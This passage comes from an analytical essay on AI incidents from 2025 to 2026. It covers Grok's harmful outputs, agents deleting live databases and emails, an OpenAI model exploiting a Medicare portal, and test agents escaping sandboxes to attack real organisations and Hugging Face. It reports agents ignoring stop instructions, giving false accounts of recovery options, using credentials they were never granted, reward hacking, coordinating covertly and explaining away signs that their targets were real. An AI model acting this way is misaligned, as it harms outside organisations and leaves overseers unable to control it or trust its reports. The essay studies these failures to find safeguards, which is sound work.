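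In the closest published test, Modi, Menz and colleagues gave five models the same system-level instructions to answer health questions falsely but convincingly (*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, 2025). They asked each model ten questions twice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and xAI's Grok Beta gave disinformation every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of its 20 answers.

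Under the same instructions, one model produced 60% less disinformation than the others. We can't infer from this how much hate speech Claude would have produced in July. The health instructions explicitly required falsehoods, whereas xAI's old instructions required bluntness and a matching tone. A model trained to refuse obvious requests for harm might not recognise xAI's instructions as dangerous. All five models are also now old.

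Later comparisons, which used requests from users instead of hidden instructions, also found large differences between chatbots. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* found that ChatGPT and Claude resisted every request for health disinformation, while Grok, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI were substantially vulnerable. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how six chatbots responded to antisemitic and extremist material. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk’s Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* reports that Claude came first and Grok last, partly because Grok kept track of context poorly over several turns. These studies tested whole products, so filters around the models may explain some of the differences.

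The July episode was therefore probably a failure of both the instructions and the model. The old instructions triggered it, and a model better at refusing to join in with hate speech would probably have produced less of it.

### Undressing people in photographs

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses, and Grok often did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok continued to make sexualised images even when users said the people in them hadn't consented.

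The dispute this time was over what the company had chosen to allow, and nobody blamed old code. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Vergnolle replies that the company had removed the necessary safeguards, or never built them, to be fast and edgy. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

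Users requested the images and the company's tool made them, so both contributed to the harm. But the company could prevent it far more easily, because one restriction applies to every user. The company, now called SpaceXAI, later blocked people from using the separate Grok service to generate images of real people in revealing clothes, after pressure from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

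Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has yet decided whether X broke the law over these images. In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties on illegal content. If it finds against X, it can fine the company up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Its investigation also found that some account holders could see pornography on X without proving their age. X has since corrected this. Gaps in UK law prevented Ofcom from investigating how people made illegal images in the separate Grok service.

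The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

### Change control for prompts

Software companies have long used change control, a set of rules for changing a running system. Typically, a second person approves the exact change, and staff test it and keep a quick way to undo it. The May edit skipped the approval step. xAI had a review process, but an employee could bypass it, so the company needed software that would reject any prompt without a second approval. This would probably have stopped the edit, unless the second person also wanted it.

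The July update needed a slightly different check, because a reviewer of the new code might not have noticed that it switched on old instructions. Before launch, a program could have compared the full text the model was about to receive with the last approved version. It would have found eleven extra instructions, and it would have passed any update that left the text unchanged. In its statement, xAI describes detailed tests that it runs before connecting a new model to Grok, but the July failure came from a change to the code around the model.

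A gradual launch would also have limited the damage. If a chatbot writes 10,000 replies an hour, a bad instruction affects 160,000 replies in 16 hours, but only 1,600 if the company first tries it on 1% of them. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and didn't turn off Grok's replies until after 3 pm, so a quick way to undo the update would have helped too.

The ways of dividing the alignment problem add little to this for the May and July failures. The 2018 division into specification, robustness and assurance covers both failures under assurance, which includes monitoring and control. But it would more naturally lead a team to watch Grok's answers than to compare versions of its input, so it meets the first criterion and only part of the second. The division into outer and inner alignment doesn't cover an edited prompt. Google DeepMind's 2025 scheme would class the July failure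 as a mistake and leave it to ordinary safety engineering, which is good advice in this case.

Change control would have done much less to prevent Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, because xAI launched the new model deliberately and nobody had added a bad instruction without authorization. Gabriel's 2020 question of whose values a system should follow is more useful here. A team that asked it would have had to decide what Grok should do when a user asks for its opinion. The team could then have asked Grok about a dozen disputed subjects and read the searches it displayed. This meets both criteria.

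Misuse was already a standard category by 2019, and it suggests an even simpler test of the image tool, asking it to undress an adult volunteer in a photograph. This would have revealed the fault in minutes, but it would have helped only a company willing to restrict the tool. Change control has the same weakness, though it would at least have recorded who approved the feature.

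## Agents with too much access, 2025 and 2026

Grok's failures caused harm through its posts. An agent also runs commands, so it can delete a company's records before anyone reads its output.

A deployer can tell an agent not to do something, or make the agent unable to do it. Suppose a firm wants an agent to write a weekly sales report. The firm could add "never change the sales records" to the system prompt, which the model will usually, but not always, follow. Or it could give the agent a database account that can read records but not change them. The database will then reject any command to change or delete a record.

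The second approach is the rule of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It gives people and programs only the access they need, which limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, applies the same thinking to language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its list of risks for applications built on these models, gives three root causes:

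- Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools it doesn't need. For example, a tool chosen for reading documents may also be able to delete them.
- Excessive permissions means that the agent's accounts can do more than the job requires, such as changing a database when the agent only has to read it.
- Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take drastic actions without anyone approving them.

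The OWASP entry applies regardless of why the model went wrong. OWASP recommends enforcing permissions in the database or mail server instead of relying on the model to decide which actions are allowed.

### Replit's code freeze

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, began writing in July 2025 about Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary English. He had a prototype within hours, and by 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with fake data and reports, and then that it had deleted his database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) sets out his posts in order.

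Fortune reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". The freeze was only an instruction, and when he tried to impose another on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases, so he couldn't get the data back. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked.

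| Claim | Who made it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent doing development work deleted live data | Lemkin | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| The agent broke a freeze | Lemkin | The agent's messages agreed; Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes |
| The agent "panicked" when its queries returned nothing | The agent | None |
| Nobody could restore the database | The agent | False, since Lemkin restored it |

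The agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence, as Grok's account of its instructions was. Lemkin's account also has gaps. The Stack points out that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also notes that Replit's documentation did describe database rollbacks, and that "production" was an overstated term for a project only days old. But Masad also used the word "production", and he said the deletion "should never be possible".

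The deletion was possible because Replit's product let an agent doing development work write to live data. The model's errors were changing data during a freeze and giving Lemkin false advice that could have led him to abandon records he still had. SFist quotes Lemkin advising anyone using agents to understand exactly what data they can touch, "because they will touch it". After the deletion, Replit automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved rollback and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most because it protects live data even if the agent ignores instructions.

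### Three deletions in 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost its course platform on 26 February 2026. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, is unusually complete. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud. Claude worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and records what it manages in a "state file". Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

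Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing servers and began to create new ones. He stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform files across for comparison. Without his noticing, Claude unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Claude then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the live platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

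Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake had only created duplicates. The deletion also required an account that could destroy live servers, which Grigorev had given Claude, and a command that skipped Terraform's usual confirmation prompt. Claude's error was to swap the state file and then run "destroy" without checking what the command now covered. Grigorev blamed himself for letting Claude run such commands at all.

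Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had a similar experience with her email in early 2026. For weeks she had tried OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on a small test inbox. She then asked it to look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison quotes, she explains that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input. Her instruction was lost in the process. OpenClaw began clearing out old emails and carried on after she typed "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW".

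Accounts differ on the damage. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete them. The cause is also uncertain, because the explanation comes from Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, and that she wondered if she had missed one.

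Yue had allowed the agent to delete emails when its task only required reading them. If her diagnosis is right, the software around the model had removed her first instruction from its input, so the model didn't disobey it. But the model still went from suggesting deletions to making them, and if the software delivered her later messages while it was working, it ignored them.

On 24 April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, using a credential that nobody had meant it to use. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the product when its credentials failed. It searched other files, found an access token, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's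 data. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the database's backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and hadn't realised that it could also delete data. The company had left the token where the agent could find it, and Railway had given it more access than its purpose required. The model used the token without permission and guessed that the deletion would be safe. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions that some of these details come from the chatbot's own account. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says that Railway recovered the data and added a delay before deletions take effect.

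### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, as part of training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an unreleased model how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

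The portal had a flaw that let anyone run commands on its server through the public interface without a password, and the model found and used it. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The company's first email to the Australian agency, on 10 September, had said there was no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI changed that account within three weeks.

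OpenAI had given the model open access to the internet without the full safeguards of its public products, and the agency was running an old portal with a serious flaw. Neither OpenAI nor the agency had decided to let the model read internal files. The model contributed to the failure by continuing to look for a way in after the portal denied it access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", although his deputy called the impact relatively minor.

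OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Documents tabled in parliament on 23 November show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

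Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but the new hack suggests that the precautions made breaches easier to notice without reliably preventing them.

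In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no law, and that the government plans a new regulator and is considering making it an offence to fail to prevent harm. The offence would apply to companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. A court would then have to decide which steps are reasonable, and limiting a model's access would be an obvious candidate.

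### If the agent was told not to

Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool that ignored all orders and deleted the database. An agent that ignores a plain instruction has failed whatever its permissions, just as an employee who wiped records after being told to leave them alone would be at fault even if the manager had foolishly handed over the password. Permissions also can't express most of what people want. A firm can stop an agent from sending emails, but it can't set a permission that means "don't annoy our best customer", so it needs a model that follows instructions.

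Permissions exist because people and programs sometimes fail. An agent that does 20 tasks a day and ignores an important instruction once in every 1,000 tasks would do so about seven times a year. A model ten times as reliable would still have about an even chance of doing so at least once a year. If the agent can't reach live records, none of those lapses will delete them.

Both arguments are sound but limited. Replit's model failed, and Replit could easily have prevented the damage without waiting for a better model. The controlled reconstruction by Wang and colleagues supports this, since the models destroyed records only when the databases were shared.

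The reply works less well for the PocketOS and Medicare cases, because those models searched for access that nobody had intended them to have. Almost every organisation has a forgotten token or an outdated website, and a model that searches for ways round a refusal will eventually find one. Better permissions at one company do little to protect other people's websites. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The model and the developer that trained it deserve more of the blame in these cases than in the Replit case.

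### What confirmations cost

The most cautious response is to make a person approve everything. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. This is safe, but it loses much of the benefit of using an agent. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, someone spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. Requiring approval only for the five actions that could destroy something would cut that to two and a half minutes.

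People are also more likely to consider each request properly if they are asked less often. Grigorev saw Claude announce the "destroy" command and let it run because the reason sounded sensible. He might have approved it in a confirmation box too, unless the box had listed the servers that would be deleted. Saltzer and Schroeder included "psychological acceptability" among their design principles, meaning that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly.

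A request for confirmation also has to reach a person by a route the agent doesn't control. Yue required approval, but only in an instruction that the software later dropped. If Railway had merely asked the program making the request to confirm it, the agent could have confirmed it itself.

Several other protections hardly interrupt anyone. OpenClaw could have made its suggestions with read-only access to Yue's email. A company can delay deletions for a day, or keep backups where the agent's account can't reach them, without slowing the agent. Research on the open web is harder to restrict. OpenAI could have limited its model to saved copies of web pages, which would have kept it from sending commands to the Medicare server. But the model would also have lost access to interactive statistics portals, where it might have found the answer legitimately. A list of approved websites wouldn't have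 prevented the commands, since a Medicare statistics portal would belong on it.

### Excessive agency and the older divisions

An earlier version of the excessive agency entry, *LLM08*, gave the same three root causes in 2023, well before any of these incidents. A team can apply the category before launch by listing every tool and account the agent has and asking whether the job requires each one. Such lists would have shown that Replit's development agent could change live data, Grigorev's agent could destroy servers, and Yue's could delete emails. An agent with a separate database or read-only access would pass this check. The category therefore meets both criteria in these three cases, though it draws much of this from the 1975 rule.

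The check is less reliable for PocketOS. PocketOS was wrong about what its own token could do, so the team would have had to list every token in every file the agent could read and test what each one could do. The Medicare portal case fits the category, but the check would probably have failed there, because a team asking whether a research model needed the internet would have said yes.

Some ways of dividing the alignment problem lead to nearly the same advice. The 2016 list, for example, includes a cleaning robot that ideally wouldn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it didn't plan to use the water there. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper came out a few months before the Replit deletion, and a team that followed its advice on access control would probably have separated the development and production databases.

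Outer alignment is the most useful division for the Medicare case, although it doesn't cover a shared database or a token with too many permissions. A developer training a model to answer research questions should ask what else could earn a high score, and one possibility is breaking into a server that holds the answer. The developer could set its own test server to refuse access to some answers, then count how often the model reports that it couldn't find them. A model would pass if it stopped when refused and fail if it behaved as OpenAI's did in June, so the developer would find the problem before the model reached anyone else's website.

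## Test agents that reached real systems, July 2026

The model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was still in training and testing, and no customer was using it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other cases in which models under test had got into outside organisations' systems. These models were not on sale in that form, but they still had a deployment context. The organisations they broke into had never agreed to take part. Anthropic argued publicly that the setting was more to blame than its models, but revised that view six weeks later.

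Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, on another machine and ask the model to break in and find it. They turn off the filters that normally block hacking, so they can measure what the model can do without them. The exercise is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

### A prompt that was wrong about the internet

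OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude reached the internet and broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

According to each prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

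| Model | Runs | What happened to outsiders | What the model did about signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Its malicious software package ran on 15 systems, and it got into a security company's infrastructure | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
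| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into one company's application | Concluded that the company was real and stopped |

The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

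Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic noted that its newest model had behaved best, but warned that this was not a controlled comparison. The three models faced different exercises and found different evidence, so the table can't show which is safest.

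### What changed Anthropic's mind

Anthropic published a longer assessment on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked real systems. Anthropic had missed it in the first search, and found no others as serious when it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

The company still thought that sealing off the exercises would have prevented all four incidents. But it now also blamed the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. It admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

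To find out what had influenced the models, Anthropic's researchers edited what the model had seen at certain points in the transcripts and reran it from there. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1%. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the real internet when it wasn't carrying out an attack.

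Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. The researchers added this evidence just before the point where it committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the test environment in roughly 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. It dropped its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of replays.

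The internal model may have stopped by luck. When the researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if a model that carries on once is also likely to carry on the next time, it might not stop at all.

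The tests also show how much the setting mattered. The internal model had started looking elsewhere after its assigned target automatically shut down. When the researchers offered it a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

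In a similar simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. By the counterfactual test, the July 2026 case was a joint failure, because closing the connection would have prevented the harm and a better model would probably have reduced it.

These results have limits. The replays began mid-attack, so the model may have continued partly because the transcript already showed it attacking. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the answers, and it was investigating its own products. It has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would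 get the same access to internal systems as employees. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on these incidents yet.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident involved far more agents. In early July, the company launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. They got out by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

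Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the agents that found the board had impossible tasks, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat.

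OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives similar evidence. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of all the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the agents were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had their flags but had used a shortcut to get them, and expected the scorer to reject them for that reason. OpenAI says its scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so breaking into Hugging Face couldn't have raised those agents' scores. OpenAI's account still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident.

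OpenAI identified four problems in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. During one of the main model's training runs, complex cheating became more common and training reinforced it. OpenAI thinks agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained them to work together on other tasks.

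Anthropic has some evidence that training can have this effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

OpenAI also blamed its own precautions. The tests lacked the monitoring it used elsewhere, which it says would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs and failed to act on others. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

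When OpenAI later ran a test with the harness and system prompt from the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This shows that context had a huge effect but, as with xAI's prompt edits, it doesn't show why the models were inclined to behave that way.

The independent investigation can't settle that question either, because it did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about.

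### When a false belief is an excuse

Both companies had turned off safeguards and given some agents tasks they couldn't complete as intended. Yet OpenAI's models deserve more of the blame, because OpenAI had told them to use only the intended weakness in each exercise and because, according to Wijk and colleagues, they realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. A few refused, which shows that the setting didn't force them to take part.

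Agents in both incidents acted on false beliefs. To decide whether a belief excuses an action, we can ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the belief had been true. Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, and if it had been, publishing its package would have harmed nobody and might have been a good way to find the flag. OpenAI's agents believed the scorer checked how they found their flags, but breaking into Hugging Face would have been wrong even if that had been true.

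The belief also has to be reasonable. Suppose a film company tells a locksmith that every house on a street is part of the set and asks him to open the doors. He does nothing wrong by opening the first one. But if he finds a family living there and still opens the next house, he shares the blame with the film company.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that it was a legitimate one. Mythos 5 saw signs that its target was real and explained them away. In one replay it put the chance that the target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%, or even lower, when the researchers asked why it was going ahead. Even a 5% chance is too high to justify going ahead, because a model that attacks 100 targets at those odds will hit about five real organisations.

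A deployer can make such mistakes less likely by wording the prompt differently. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open by mistake, whereas the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat everything it finds as fake.

### Outside critics and the British tests

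Some outsiders continued to blame the test environment after September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." This fairly summarizes Anthropic's position in July, but it overlooks the replays, in which Mythos 5 often continued after acknowledging that its target might be real.

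The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, had already taken a more serious view. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) classed the incidents as signs of a loss of human control, at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. It also described the Hugging Face attack as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a goal that worked well in training but causes bad behaviour elsewhere. That label is harder to justify, since OpenAI found that training had reinforced cheating, and a model that then cheats in a test is doing what it was rewarded for in training.

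IST's best evidence against blaming the setting comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On 4 August the institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its own hacking tests. IST counted 17 such actions, 15 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened.

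But IST also found three conditions in all the incidents: testers had turned off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Testers can change all three without retraining a model.

We don't know how common such incidents are at other companies. In May 2026 METR published a report on internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. That total covers behaviour much milder than attacks on outsiders, and companies that look harder will find more. In August, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

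### An open connection and an impossible task

Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented the Claude incidents by trying to reach the internet from every machine and account in an exercise before starting it. If the exercise was properly sealed, every attempt would fail. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper had recommended access control around models, which covers this fault and suggests the check, though security engineers would have suggested it without the paper.

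That check wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Reward hacking, a heading in the 2016 list of accident problems, works better here. A team using it would give agents impossible tasks and count how many reported the problem and how many cheated. OpenAI could have started with the obvious candidates, 198 exercises that no model had ever solved. Reward hacking therefore meets both criteria for the cheating, though testing one agent at a time could have missed the message board.

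The DeepMind paper is less helpful for diagnosing the Claude models. It separates misalignment from mistakes by whether a system knew it was doing harm, and Mythos 5's answers about that depended on how the researchers asked. The model admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% of the time when told its answer would be private.

Distributional shift, another heading from 2016, fits better, because these models carried habits suited to hacking exercises onto the real internet. A team using this heading could have built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and signs that some targets were real, then checked whether the model stopped. The team would have had reason to try this before the incidents, because realistic exercises are supposed to look real. Distributional shift meets the first criterion but only most of the second, because the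 team would still have had to think of removing the permitted solution. Anthropic says it had never run such a test before these incidents, and it has since added one.

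## Sorting the causes of many incidents, 2016 to 2026

Facebook's ranking formula, the health-care risk score and the attack on Hugging Face all attracted unusual attention, so they can't show how often the deployment context causes harm. Counting many incidents might show this. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Anyone counting causes must first decide what qualifies as one and how many each incident can have.

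### Why it happened and what harm it did

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates taxonomies of the harm an incident did from taxonomies of its cause. One harm taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm. Another, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. A harm label reveals little about the cause, because "loss of data" could describe a deletion by a careless model, one that a hostile user requested, or one that a shared database made possible.

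Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI was an early attempt to sort causes. It classified dangers by when they arose (before or after deployment) and by their source (a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system itself). The MIT repository's causal taxonomy is derived from it and has three parts: entity (whether a human or an AI system caused the harm), intent (whether the outcome was intentional) and timing (whether the cause came before or after deployment). These are quick to record. But "human" could mean the engineer who chose a reward, the deployer who handed over a password or the user who asked for something illegal, so that label alone won't help anyone decide what to repair.

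The AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) is more technical. It records the system's purpose (such as recognising faces), the technology it used, and the technical fault that caused the failure (such as biased data). Coders mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is sensible because news reports seldom establish the cause. Because the scheme classifies technical faults, it has no obvious place for causes such as a sales target or a rushed launch.

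The database also hosts the CSET and MIT schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

### A chain of causes, borrowed from aviation

Aviation investigators sort causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision and the organisation. If a tired pilot misreads an instrument, the misreading is the unsafe act and tiredness is the condition, but the investigator also asks who approved the roster (supervision) and whether the airline had cut its staff (the organisation).

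Ezell and colleagues adapted this chain of causes to AI agents. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, including its training data, learning methods, system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular use. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from system and contextual factors.

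For example, an agent might follow hidden instructions on a web page and send a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and poor filtering of the agent's input is a system factor. Developers could address the first by blocking the page and the second by improving the filter.

Ezell and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, an investigator can classify a reward function as a system factor, a contextual factor or both. This would be a serious flaw in a scheme for counting causes, because two careful coders could report different totals, but it matters much less in a scheme for finding repairs.

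The framework's three categories for agents also leave out supervisors and the organisation, which two of the aviation scheme's four levels cover. Commercial pressure, such as OpenAI's interest in how often people returned to ChatGPT, therefore has no category of its own.

Investigators also need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system, and details of its tools, but outsiders seldom have these. Public databases depend on voluntary reports, so they usually lack sensitive records such as the agent's written reasoning.

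### What 1,901 incidents had in common

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied simpler rules to far more incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They could compare 1,901 of these with what the companies involved had told US investors about AI risks.

Claude Opus 5.5 read each incident's records and linked articles and had to support every label with a quotation. It assigned each incident one of MIT's 24 subdomains for the type of risk, and one of the three layers in Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 evaluation scheme for where the harm first arose.

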